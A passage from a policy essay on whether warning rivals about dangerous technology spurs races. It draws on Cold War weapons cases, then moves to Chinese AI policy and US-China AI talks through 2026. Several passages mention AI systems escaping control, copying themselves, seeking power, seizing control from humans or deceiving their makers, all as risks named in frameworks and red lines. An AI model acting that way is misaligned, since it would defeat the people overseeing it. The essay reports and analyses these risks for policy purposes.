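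Nobody can know whether an earlier offer would have worked. David Holloway, the leading Western historian of the Soviet project, thinks in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that Stalin would have wanted his own bomb even if Roosevelt had taken Bohr's advice. That seems right, given how much Stalin distrusted his allies and how early his spies started work. *Soviet nuclear espionage in the USA during world War II* reports that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, considered atomic bombs relatively unimportant in a full-scale war. They pursued the secret anyway, which suggests that they cared about more than the bomb's military use. But Stimson thought that an approach could make even a nuclear-armed Soviet Union less hostile, so his advice could be good even if Stalin insisted on having the bomb. The failure of the Baruch plan doesn't test that idea.

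The same article makes the doubtful claim that Soviet agents obtained the last information they needed for their bomb by questioning Bohr in November 1945. If true, this would suggest that scientists who favour openness are a security risk. But Fuchs had already described the bomb in June, and the American government had published a long technical report on the project in August. The physicists Hans Bethe, Kurt Gottfried and Roald Sagdeev examined the questions and answers in 1995 and concluded that Bohr had not given away secrets.

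### False messages about germ weapons

A rival can also react to false information. On 25 November 1969, President Nixon announced that the United States was ending its offensive biological weapons programme, and over the next three years the country destroyed its stocks and converted the facilities. At about the same time, American agencies were secretly telling Moscow that the programme was continuing.

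The FBI and the US Army began feeding Soviet intelligence misleading information about chemical and biological weapons in 1965. After Nixon's announcement, they used a double agent to send messages claiming that a covert offensive programme continued. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, calls this "incomprehensibly foolish" and reports that other government agencies did not know about it. The National Security Council and the CIA found out early in 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year. One channel was Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence officer who secretly worked for the Americans. Garthoff (2000), a former American diplomat, drew attention to the affair in the article *Polyakov's Run*. Its summary includes the question of whether American intelligence had been "a little too clever".

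At the end of 1971, the Soviet leadership approved a huge expansion of its germ weapons programme. In April 1972, it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, and then violated the treaty for about two decades. If Soviet leaders believed the double agent, they would have thought the Americans were cheating too.

But the Soviet Union already had a programme, started in 1928, and several powerful people wanted a bigger one. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, credits the expansion mainly to Yuri Ovchinnikov, an ambitious biochemist who advised the Politburo. Ovchinnikov knew that Soviet biology was far behind the West and wanted money for genetic engineering. In a possibly apocryphal remark, he said that the Central Committee would never pay for ten medicines, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support."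 According to a defector, he wrote to the committee in 1970 or early 1971 to argue that modern biotechnology was vital for weapons. He reportedly modelled the letter on a physicist's appeal to Stalin for a nuclear programme.

Ovchinnikov needed an ally in the armed forces and found one in General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing programme. Some of Smirnov's colleagues thought germ weapons were useless in the nuclear age, and Nixon's decision could have strengthened their case. Smirnov probably replied that the Americans had only moved their programme into companies and universities. Soviet military intelligence could help him, since it routinely exaggerated American capabilities to win money for the armed forces. Open American publications helped too. In 1970 a US Army journal ran a lead article on "ethnic weapons", germs or toxins that would harm only some races. Soviet officers would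 have assumed the article had official approval, because a similar article in a Soviet journal almost always would have had it.

Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who wrote the standard history of the programme, have described the effect of the deception differently. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, which summarises their 2012 book, reports that they considered the deception "a horrendous mistake" that may have reinforced an existing Soviet belief in a hidden American programme. Two years later, Leitenberg told Congress that the deception had not affected the Soviet decision. He based this on interviews with former officials and senior scientists, and noted that Central Committee papers from 1986 to 1992 never mention the American messages.

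His conclusion is stronger than that evidence supports. The papers date from at least fifteen years after the decision, and the records of the decision itself remain secret. Zilinskas notes that even managers in the civilian part of the programme lacked the clearance to know how leaders had made such choices. The view in the 2012 book is more cautious and easier to defend. The false messages probably did not cause the expansion, but they could have given Smirnov and Ovchinnikov a better argument while the leadership was deciding.

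The case also shows that honest reassurance can fail. Nixon had made the kind of sacrifice that is supposed to reassure a rival, and had done so in front of the American and foreign press. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister and three colleagues visited former weapons buildings that the Americans were turning into cancer laboratories, and the minister complained that the visit was superficial. Soviet weapons scientists later recalled that the KGB had told all of them in briefings that America was still developing germ weapons. The most senior intelligence officials, who saw the raw reports, would have known that this was false, according to Zilinskas. A government can therefore reassure a rival's best-informed officials and still fail to persuade the rival government, if other officials benefit from the fear.

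The treaty also didn't allow either side to check the other's compliance. Leitenberg notes that Britain's original draft included on-site verification and a ban on research, but the Americans and Soviets removed both. When defectors later revealed the Soviet programme, American and British leaders and officials pressed Mikhail Gorbachev and his foreign minister up to fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991 to close it. Gorbachev knew the programme existed but denied it, and Soviet military officials habitually lied to him about it. The private pressure neither stopped the programme nor started a new arms race.

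Technical information had a clearer effect than any of these messages. After 1945 Soviet scientists learned from two books by Theodor Rosebury, a leading figure in the wartime American programme, who stressed spreading germs as a fine mist, and this became the main Soviet method. The Soviets also built a small bomb that closely resembled an American design from a declassified report. The United States reclassified many of its documents in 2001, decades too late. This kind of detail is the greatest concern in giving a rival ideas, because a rival that has already decided to build a weapon can learn from it how to do so.

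### A formula for nerve gas

The chemical side of the deception had a different aim, to make the Soviet Union waste money. In 1959 the FBI recruited Joseph Cassidy, an army sergeant, and sent him to play volleyball at a gym near the White House where a Soviet intelligence officer also played. After six months the officer invited him to dinner. Cassidy spent the next two decades pretending to be a traitor, and his handlers in Moscow trusted him partly because they believed they had found him themselves. The journalist David Wise, who uncovered the story, told C-SPAN that the Joint Chiefs of Staff had approved every document Cassidy passed on. One was a formula for a very deadly nerve gas that American scientists did not think anyone could turn into a usable weapon.

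The ploy risked helping the Soviet Union build a better weapon. Penguin Random House's description of Wise's book *Cassidy's Run* (2000) suggests it "could have spurred" Moscow to create the world's most powerful nerve gas. The Soviet Union did develop a new family of extremely toxic nerve agents, known as Novichok, from the 1970s. No Soviet record has shown that Cassidy's formula had anything to do with them, and the Soviet Union, which had a large chemical weapons programme, had its own reasons to look for better agents.

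The escalation objection applies better to both deceptions than to an honest warning. They implied that America was ahead or was cheating, and neither included a warning about a danger that both countries shared. If they did make the Soviet Union try harder, that would be a good reason not to boast or bluff to a rival about AI, but a much weaker reason not to tell a rival that an AI system might escape its makers' control.

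### Al-Qaeda's memo

An al-Qaeda memo supports the escalation objection more directly. Alan Cullison, an American reporter, found it on a computer he bought in Kabul after the Taliban fled in 2001. In the memo, dated April 1999, the group's second-in-command, Ayman al-Zawahiri, wrote of chemical and biological weapons that "we only became aware of them when the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly expressing concern about how easy they were to make.

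American officials had been expressing such concern. In November 1997 the defence secretary, William Cohen, held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television and said that the same amount of anthrax could kill half the population of a city like Washington. Zawahiri did not name Cohen or anyone else, but his memo is a clear example of an attention hazard, since he learned from his enemy's alarm which public information to take seriously.

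Al-Qaeda then set aside a few thousand dollars for the work, tested poisons on animals and recruited a Pakistani microbiologist to help it obtain anthrax. It had no working biological weapon when American forces invaded Afghanistan in late 2001. The public warnings therefore seem to have started a small project that ended without success.

Even this evidence has limits. Zawahiri was writing to persuade a colleague, so he may have exaggerated how neglected the subject had been. The group was also interested in weapons of mass destruction before the memo. A former member testified in an American court that the group had tried to buy uranium in Sudan in the early 1990s. And a Japanese cult's 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway had already shown the world what nerve gas could do.

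More importantly, al-Qaeda wanted to cause mass death, so learning that anthrax was dangerous made the group more interested in it. A state's leaders do not normally want to lose control of their own AI, so for them a warning about its dangers is partly a reason for caution. The memo is strong evidence against publicising easy ways to cause a catastrophe where terrorists can hear, but much weaker evidence against warning a government about a danger to itself.

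### Five years to win an argument about missile defence

In the 1960s American officials tried to persuade the Soviet Union that defending its cities against nuclear missiles would make it less safe. They reasoned that each side refrained from attacking because the other could retaliate. If the Soviet Union built a defence that might stop American missiles, the United States would build more missiles to get through it, and the Soviets would do the same if the Americans built a defence. Both would spend heavily and face more warheads than before.

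The Soviet Union already knew how missile defences worked, since it was building a system around Moscow. In June 1967, at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, President Johnson and his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, presented the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, with a new argument about the consequences of such defences. By McNamara's later account, Kosygin was furious and insisted that defence was moral and offence immoral. The summit ended without an agreement to start talks.

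American scientists had been making the same case to Soviet colleagues for several years, at the Pugwash conferences on science and world affairs and in smaller meetings, which would now be called Track 2 dialogues. At first the Soviet scientists were as dismissive as Kosygin, but some changed their minds. In July 1967, a few weeks after Glassboro, the physicist Andrei Sakharov wrote to the Soviet leadership in favour of a joint moratorium on missile defences. Moscow agreed in 1968 to hold talks, which began in November 1969. In May 1972 the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited each to two defended sites, with at most 100 interceptors at each site.

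The political scientist Matthew Evangelista, in *Unarmed Forces* (1999), gives the scientists' meetings an important part of the credit. The meetings gave Soviet experts an argument they could make to their own leaders, who would have distrusted it coming from Americans. But the system around Moscow also had technical problems, and in September 1967 the United States announced that it would build its own defence, which gave Soviet leaders a reason to fear a competition they might lose. Some American officials believed that this mattered more than any argument, and we cannot tell from the treaty alone who was right. Both explanations could be true, because the American programme made the problem urgent and the scientists had already described a solution.

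There is no sign that the American argument made the Soviet Union build more defences. But in the five years between Glassboro and the treaty, the Soviet Union more than doubled its number of long-range land-based missiles, and the United States began to put several warheads on each of its own. The summit did not cause these programmes, which were already under way, but it did not slow them either. A similar delay would be a serious problem for AI, where several generations of a technology can appear in five years.

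### Locks on nuclear weapons

The closest case to sharing AI safety methods involves permissive action links (PALs), locks that prevent anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without the right code. The Kennedy administration ordered them in 1962 for American weapons in Europe because it worried that allied soldiers or a rogue officer might use the weapons without permission. An unauthorised Soviet launch would have been at least as bad for Americans as an American one, so US officials wanted the Soviet Union to install locks too.

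The United States told the Soviet Union roughly what the locks on its nuclear weapons did and why they were useful, but not how to build them. In December 1962 John McNaughton, a senior Pentagon official, described the idea in a public speech, partly so that Moscow would hear it. Scientists also discussed it with Soviet colleagues. The United States kept the designs secret because a rival that knew exactly how a lock worked might learn to disable or bypass it, and the details could also have revealed something about the warhead.

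Jeffrey Ding examines this and later cases in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024). He argues that what a state has to share depends on how complex the safety technology is. If the idea is simple, a rival's engineers can work out the rest from a general description. If the technology is complex, they also need practical know-how that is hard to write down and that experts pass on by working together. Working together requires more trust and exposes more secrets. The first locks were simple, so the United States could encourage the Soviet Union to adopt them without handing over a blueprint. By the time Chinese weapons scientists showed interest in American locks in the 1990s, the technology had become much more sophisticated, and Washington decided not to share it.

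It is harder to establish what the Soviet Union did with the information. It eventually fitted electronic locks to its weapons, but its leaders had always kept tight control of warheads and might have installed the locks anyway. No available Soviet document shows that an engineer or official acted because of McNaughton's speech. Sharing the information probably did little harm, because a lock does not make a warhead more powerful. But a government that trusts its locks may be willing to send weapons closer to the front, where they are easier to use.

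Some writers now overstate how much the United States and the Soviet Union worked together on the locks. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) refers to "cooperation with the Soviet Union" on them and offers it as a precedent for making competitors' AI safer. RAND also concludes that contact between experts can be critical to later cooperation, a lesson the missile defence case supports at least as well as the locks do. Like Sheehan, it worries that technical help could also improve a rival's capabilities, and it thinks risk management protocols or incident reporting may be a safer subject.

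The Cold War offers a precedent for that, too. In September 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might lead to a nuclear explosion. Each also promised to maintain and improve its own safeguards as it thought necessary. Neither had to reveal a design or give up a weapon. The two countries signed the ABM Treaty eight months later.

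### The cases side by side

| Case | What the rival heard | What it already knew | What it did next | Did the message matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing articles, 1942 | Nothing, which Flerov took as a clue | Details of the British project, from spies | Started a small bomb programme | Perhaps a little |
| Bohr's plea, 1944 | Nothing, because leaders rejected the plea | That the bomb project existed, and much about it | Continued its small programme | Nobody sent it |
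| Truman's hint, 1945 | That America had a powerful new weapon | How the plutonium bomb worked | Began a crash programme after Hiroshima | Probably much less than Hiroshima |
| Germ weapon deception, 1969–1971 | That America was secretly continuing its programme | How to make germ weapons | Greatly expanded its own programme | Disputed; perhaps it strengthened existing fears |
| Nerve gas deception, 1960s | A formula for a deadly gas | How to make other nerve gases | Developed new nerve agents | No known evidence |
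| Public alarm before al-Qaeda's 1999 memo | That such weapons were easy to make | Perhaps little, though it had sought uranium | Started a small, unsuccessful project | Yes, by its own account |
| Missile defence, 1967–1972 | That defences would speed up the race | How to build defences | Rejected the argument, then signed a treaty | Probably, along with other causes |
| Locks on weapons, from 1962 | What the locks did, but not how to build them | How to control its own warheads in other ways | Later installed locks | Plausible but unproven |

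These cases are a biased sample of what happens when states talk to rivals. Historians remember Flerov's letter because the Soviet Union built a bomb, and they remember Glassboro because a treaty followed. If an ambassador delivered a warning, received a polite answer and saw nothing change, hardly anyone would have written about it. Failures that stayed secret are also missing, including any warning that convinced a rival to start a programme nobody has yet discovered. Seven of the eight cases involve the Soviet Union, whose most important records remain closed. Only two cases, missile defence and weapon locks, were honest messages to a rival government about a shared danger. Neither seems to have made the Soviet Union race harder, but even if three in four such messages started a race, there would be a 1 in 16 chance that two chosen at random did not.

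## China's response to AI warnings and talks since 2016

China's leaders already know that AI is powerful, so a foreign ambassador's warning could add little. Stalin was in a similar position with the atomic bomb, because his spies had already told him so much about it. On 12 September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay citing the abilities of American companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. He warned that "certain nations and organizations" could now find software vulnerabilities at scale and carry out complex hacking, according to The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026). Chinese officials are also familiar with the idea of losing control of AI. In September 2024 a national standards committee published an AI Safety Governance Framework, which lists the risk that AI will acquire resources on its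 own, copy itself and try to seize control from humans.

But the people who set budgets may not worry about a risk just because an official document mentions it. Chen was writing about AI in the hands of "hostile forces", and a state can reduce that danger by having better AI than its enemies. A warning could still add evidence that AI can escape the control of whoever builds it, including a Chinese company, and that evidence would encourage care. A warning could also add an honest estimate of how soon this might happen. That is riskier, because a government that learns superintelligence may be two years away instead of twenty has reason to speed up its own AI development as well as to worry.

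### AlphaGo and the 2017 plan

The best-known claim that foreign news started a Chinese race concerns AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go. In March 2016 it beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol four games to one. In *AI Superpowers* (2018), the investor Kai-Fu Lee reports that more than 280 million people in China watched, and calls AlphaGo's victories the country's "Sputnik moment". In May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the Chinese player then ranked first in the world. Less than two months later, China's State Council published a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

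Ke Jie's defeat came too late to explain the plan, since the science minister, Wan Gang, had already announced in March 2017 that his ministry was drafting it. Lee Sedol's defeat is a more likely cause. The New York Times reported in 2017 that professors who had advised the government on AI thought the match had made a deep impression on politicians. But the government was already interested in AI. In July 2015 it had made AI one of eleven priorities in its "Internet Plus" policy for modernising the economy, and the Chinese Academy of Engineering seems to have begun a strategic study of AI a few months before the match. AlphaGo didn't give Chinese officials the idea for the plan, but it probably made the plan bigger and more urgent.

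American policy documents may have had a similar effect. In October 2016 the Obama White House published a report on the future of AI and a strategy for funding research. The Chinese plan notes early on that the major developed countries treat AI as a way to strengthen their competitiveness and security, and that they are rushing out their own plans. Its drafters had clearly read foreign strategies, and the American ones were the most prominent.

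This supports the escalation objection's claim that a government can react to what it learns about AI abroad. AlphaGo showed China that the technology worked, and the American strategy showed that a rival valued it. But neither AlphaGo nor the American reports warned of a shared danger, and the White House report concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy". A state is most likely to try harder to develop AI when it learns about the technology's power and a rival's interest in it but hears little about the danger.

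### Is China racing to AGI?

Some Chinese companies say openly that they are trying to build AGI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has called it his company's goal, and Alibaba's roadmap goes further, to superintelligence. Moonshot AI released its model Kimi K3 in July 2026 and claimed world-class results on several tests. The Korea Times reports that Chinese models are often cheaper than American ones and, by some measures, just as capable.

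The government's aims are less clear. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, called for more attention to *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI such as a chatbot. In January 2025 the state set up an AI investment fund of about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion). The fund is large, but it is less than a sixth of what Alibaba alone promised to invest a month later.

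Most of Beijing's national AI policy is about using the technology. The "AI Plus" initiative of August 2025 aims to bring AI into factories, hospitals, schools and government offices. Its targets are more than 70 percent adoption of smart devices and AI agents by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, and it sets no date for AGI. This fits Rendall and colleagues' view that China's public statements and conduct show little sign of a race to superintelligence.

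China's chip purchases are also a clue to whether its government thinks it is in a short race to superintelligence. The most advanced Nvidia chip that Chinese companies can buy under licence is the H200, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that there had been "a paucity of orders" for it, AsiaOne reported. He thought the Chinese were trying to build their own chips and were probably many years behind. If the Chinese government believed that superintelligence was two years away and that the winner would take everything, it would surely want every H200 it could get. The lack of orders fits better with preparing for a long industrial contest, in which it might well accept worse chips now to depend less on the United States later. Bessent has an interest in describing China as far behind, but his claim about orders is easier to believe because it doesn't make American policy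 look good.

China could still have a secret programme, and a public policy on AI adoption would be good cover for one. The open evidence suggests that several companies are racing to superintelligence while the government competes more broadly for wealth and self-reliance. If so, the fourth step of the escalation argument is plausible, because the government isn't yet in that race and has capacity it could move into it.

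### Chinese statements on extreme risk

Chinese leaders have talked about the dangers of AI for years. At Davos in January 2025, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang compared AI safety to the brakes of a car, without which nobody can accelerate with confidence. Three months later Xi Jinping told the Politburo that AI brought unprecedented risks and opportunities. In July 2026 he gave the keynote speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai for the first time. According to the German broadcaster DW, he said AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country". *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, from the Stanford project DigiChina, takes his appearance as further evidence of how much the government cares about the subject.

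Ding's comparison also shows the limits of such statements. Brakes let people drive faster, so a leader can support AI safety measures without wanting to slow AI development. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so a promise of "safe" AI may refer to preventing an escape, stopping foreign hackers or censoring a chatbot. Chen's essay was about "our political, institutional, and ideological security", which is a different concern from the fear that AI will overpower humanity.

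Some of the government's advisers have been much more explicit. Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told the UN Security Council in July 2023 that AI carried a risk of human extinction. Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, co-wrote *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024) with Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others, including Xue Lan, who has led the national expert committee on AI governance. They urged governments to be ready to halt the development of AI systems that show worrying abilities. These advisers know the subject well and have access to officials, but that access does not necessarily give them influence.

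Several of the institutions they belong to launched the China AI Safety and Development Association in February 2025, around the time of the Paris AI summit. In a 2025 report for the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, Scott Singer, Karson Elmgren and Oliver Guest found that well-connected experts had worked for years to create a Chinese counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes and eventually won the government's support. The association is a network of existing organisations, including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and its main job at first was to represent China abroad. Unlike the British institute, it had no staff of its own for testing models.

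Chinese research on AI safety has also grown. Brian Tse runs Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that studies AI safety and promotes it in China. He wrote in Time in August 2025 that Chinese technical papers on the safety of the most advanced AI had more than doubled in a year, and that China had issued more national AI standards in the first half of 2025 than in the previous three years combined. Concordia wants foreigners to take Chinese safety work seriously, so it has a reason to present these figures favourably. Many of the standards also concern ordinary product quality. Even so, the research grew while Chinese and Western scientists were meeting regularly. If this contact had discredited safety research in China, as some feared, the number of papers should have fallen.

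### Safety as a way of holding China back

Many Chinese officials and commentators nonetheless suspect that American talk of AI safety is a way of keeping China behind. The clearest evidence comes from a September 2026 essay in which Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for the whole industry to slow down. He accepted that this would eventually require cooperation with China, but he also warned that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger and asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the machines that make them.

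The Chinese foreign ministry replied two days later. Its spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance and serve nobody's interest. Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that the commerce ministry went further, calling the essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". Stan noted that the ministry had treated a chief executive's personal essay as White House policy. The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook".

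The Global Times also interviewed Chinese researchers. Xiang Ligang, who comments on technology policy, objected that Amodei wanted cooperation on pacing AI development while using restrictions on chips, computing power and models to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Lizzi Lee, of the Asia Society Policy Institute in New York, told The Korea Times that if the United States wants China to cooperate on safety while restricting its access to computing power, Beijing will ask what that cooperation looks like.

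These replies are good evidence of suspicion, but they don't show how Beijing would respond to a slowdown that applied equally to both countries. Amodei had combined his proposal with a request to hold China back, and the officials attacked that request. In his reported remarks, Guo neither accepted a slowdown nor ruled one out. The timing was also bad, because three American security agencies had that same week accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to copy American models through distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. China's Ministry of Commerce had already answered similar accusations against Moonshot in July, arguing that companies in both countries use distillation widely (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026).

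China can also use safety to put pressure on the United States. On 30 August a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster said that substantive talks would require Washington to prove that its own AI companies obeyed the same rules on safety, disclosure and audits. Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) described the tone as strident. Yet the talks went ahead within a month, while Trump was still publicly rejecting new guardrails. Hostile statements from Beijing therefore don't reliably predict whether its officials will attend talks.

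### Talks before 2026

Experts began talking before governments did. In October 2019 the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University started a Track 2 dialogue on AI and national security. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, led the Chinese side. The Financial Times reported that people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere met Chinese experts privately in Geneva in July and October 2023 to discuss AI risks.

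Leading scientists from China and the West also set up the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which first met in England in October 2023. At their second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, they agreed on red lines: no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks or deceive its makers about its abilities. The agreement was not binding, but Chinese participants signed it, and the list is close to what a safety treaty would need to define.

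China's government publicly joined the warnings in November 2023, when it sent a vice minister to the Bletchley Park summit and signed a declaration there that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. Two weeks later, Presidents Biden and Xi met in California and agreed to hold official talks on AI.

The United States and China held talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, but issued no joint statement. The American team included specialists from the White House and the State Department, while a diplomat in charge of relations with North America led the Chinese team. Afterwards, the Americans said they had raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese said they had taken a stern position on American restrictions. The two sides did not arrange another round.

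The two governments made more progress on a narrower subject. In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts. Sullivan's team had spent more than a year negotiating the statement. It did not slow AI development in either country, and neither had a plan to give that decision to a machine. Biden left office two months later, and the official AI talks lapsed.

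### Three presidential meetings in 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Ng and Chan (2026) later reported in *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world* that the two sides had agreed to start a dialogue on AI. Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, judged that the visit had given the two powers a more pragmatic framework for talks on AI. American specialists were more cautious, and DigiChina's introduction to *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* called the promise of the new channels uncertain.

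The two countries first held the dialogue around the time of Xi's visit to Washington in September. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, calls it their first AI dialogue. It was the first of Trump's presidency, but the countries had already held AI talks in Geneva. Stan (2026), in *'Always under human control'*, reported that, by China's account, Xi told Trump the two sides could continue the dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI.

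After the visit, both governments announced the dialogue and an incident channel. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their wording. The two texts are almost identical, with a few notable differences, but the gap was wider when Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November.

| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | Super Intelligence Dialogue | AI Dialogue |
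| Status in September | The countries "established" it | They agreed to establish it |
| Subject | Risks and benefits | Risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Military AI, after Shenzhen | Humans must take part in military decisions | AI must stay under human control; no military limits mentioned |

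The American name is misleading because Trump's administration now calls all AI "super intelligence". It doesn't mean that the two governments have agreed to discuss superintelligence in the usual sense. The White House announced that both sides had adopted the term, but the Chinese text still used "AI".

The incident channel is the most concrete result, though Berkowitz notes that it isn't clear which incidents would count or what each side would have to report. If an American AI system broke into Chinese computers, for example, Washington might prefer not to admit it. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the September summit brought no major breakthroughs, although analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from getting worse.

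Bessent wanted the dialogue to cover more than emergencies. In a speech on 10 November, he said he expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release, The Straits Times reported. Such an exchange would resemble what Sheehan recommends and would be an advance on the Geneva talks. The September texts, however, provided only for an exchange of views.

The reported understanding on military AI is vague. In one sentence on television, Bessent said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" and that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". The first phrase would cover a drone choosing a target or a computer sorting intelligence reports, but the second might cover only the order to start a war. The Czech site Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation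 or would have to confirm each strike, and notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions human control but no limits on military systems. According to Xinhua, the state news agency, Xi proposed that the two countries "ensure that AI remains under human control", as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

No written statement from the summit included the understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how it would work or who would monitor it. Both armed forces also have reasons to let machines do more. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that China's military wants AI to speed up its decisions and let it act before its enemies. The Pentagon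 announced plans in September for an Autonomous Warfare Command. The understanding is best seen as a shared attitude that officials could later turn into a rule, as the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons did for one kind of decision.

Contacts between the two militaries have also grown. Officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communications, and in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to discuss unsafe encounters at sea. They were also working on a memorandum about preventing accidents, but differing views within the American administration had slowed it, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). As of early December, a fourth meeting between Trump and Xi was due in the middle of the month at the G20 summit in Miami.

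### What the governments did not agree

Neither government accepted a slowdown at any of these meetings. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) describes how the two leaders differed publicly in Shenzhen, but Xi's call did not commit China to building anything more slowly.

Trump's position also changed within days. At the Shenzhen summit he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026) reports that on 20 November he told reporters that AI might be "too super" and that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails", without explaining what they were. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports that he also told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not if they would destroy trillions of dollars of value. He also repeated that "whoever wins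 SI wins". Chinese officials could use these remarks to support almost any theory of American intentions.

American actions were more consistent. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese organisations can rent. The presidents still held hands and briefly hugged, according to Ng (2026) in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. George Chen, a consultant who was in Shenzhen, told Ng that farm trade was much easier to advance than AI or chips, and that early results on farm trade could build trust.

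Shortly before Trump went to Beijing in May, his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Chinese organisations of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal American AI, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026).

### Did engagement speed China up?

If the escalation objection is right about China, China's AI effort should have risen more after warnings and talks than it would have without them. The table lists the main events side by side.

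| Period | Warnings and talks | Chinese funding and policy | American restrictions | Major AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–2017 | No official AI talks | National AI plan (July 2017) | Few on AI | AlphaGo |
| 2019–2022 | Track 2 talks begin (October 2019) | Continues the 2017 plan | Broad chip controls (October 2022) | ChatGPT (November 2022) |
| 2023 | Private talks in Geneva; Bletchley Park summit | Politburo backs general AI (April) | Tighter chip controls (October) | GPT-4 (March) |
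| Early 2024 | Scientists' red lines (March); Geneva talks (14 May) | Chip fund of 344 billion yuan (24 May) | Earlier controls continue | GPT-4o (May) |
| Late 2024 | Nuclear weapons statement (November) | AI Safety Governance Framework (September) | Tighter chip controls (December) | OpenAI's o1 (September) |
| 2025 | Official talks lapse; scientists meet in Shanghai (July) | AI fund of 60 billion yuan (January); AI Plus (August) | Licence required for H20 chip (April); Trump agrees to H200 sales (December) | DeepSeek-R1 (January); GPT-5 (August) |
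| May 2026 | Beijing summit | Agrees to an AI dialogue | Accusations of AI theft | |
| July 2026 | Xi's speech in Shanghai | Rejects accusations of copying | Threat of sanctions on AI companies | Kimi K3 |
| September 2026 | Slowdown call; Washington summit | Condemns the call, joins the dialogue | New accusations of copying | |
| November 2026 | Shenzhen summit | Xi calls for human control of AI | Tighter chip rules | |

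China was already planning its largest chip fund ever, worth about $47 billion, before the official talks in Geneva, though it registered the fund ten days after them. Reuters reported in September 2023 that the fund was coming, eight months before the talks and two months before Biden and Xi agreed to hold them. The registration date is therefore not strong evidence for the escalation objection. Chinese officials wanted the fund mainly because American controls had cut them off from advanced chips.

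China's 60-billion-yuan AI fund came two months after the nuclear weapons statement, but only about six weeks after the December chip controls. The controls are the more likely cause, because a ban on buying chips gives a government an obvious reason to support its own industry, and a statement about who may launch a nuclear missile gives it no reason to invest in AI companies. The talks lapsed in 2025, and China still launched AI Plus that year.

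No Chinese official or adviser is known to have named a safety warning or a meeting with Americans as a reason to spend more on AI. This is some evidence that neither led to more spending, because people in China tend to say so when foreign events push the country to try harder. Chinese advisers have talked freely about the effect of AlphaGo, and officials often cite American chip controls as a reason for self-reliance.

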